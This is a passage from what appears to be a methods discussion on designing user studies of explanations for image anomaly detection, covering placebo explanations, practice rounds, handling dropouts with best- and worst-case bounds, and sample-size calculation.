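One group of participants would see only the images, a second would also see the real explanations, and a third would see placebo explanations. A good placebo would be an explanation of the same image computed from the wrong reference set. If the reference images were tiger cubs, for example, the placebo for a leopard cub could come from a model that had processed only school buses. It would have the same two pictures and labels as the real explanation and take about as long to read, but it wouldn't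 separate the leopard's spots from the features leopards share with tigers. If the real explanations helped no more than the placebo, any benefit probably came from the extra time or from the words "new content".

Comparing an explanation with a placebo shows whether its content matters. To test whether a detailed explanation is worth the extra effort, researchers can compare it with a simpler one. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026) gave participants two levels of explanation for simulated spacecraft anomalies, the simpler of which was a likelihood score expressed in words. For images, the simpler explanation could be an anomaly map.

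All participants should practice on the same examples, with feedback, before being randomly assigned to groups. People who find the task too hard or too boring would then mostly drop out before assignment. The practice could include both good and bad explanations, so that participants learn to check them against the image.

Some people will still leave later, so the analysis should include everyone assigned to a group. One way to handle missing answers is to calculate each group's result first as if they were all wrong and then as if they were all right. Suppose 60% of those who finish answer an image correctly, with or without explanations. At the DEMUD-VIS completion rates, the share of everyone who started who would have been correct is between 48% and 68% without explanations and between about 37% and 76% with them. The true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 31 percentage points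 to a gain of 28.

The main comparison should be chosen before the data come in and should use each person's total score, so that 20 answers from one person don't count as 20 participants. Tests of individual images should correct for the number of images tested. A common rule of thumb gives the required size of each group as 16 × (standard deviation / difference)². If people's scores have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, detecting a 10-point improvement takes about 23 people per group, and detecting a 5-point improvement takes about 92. The DEMUD-VIS survey recruited enough people to detect either improvement.
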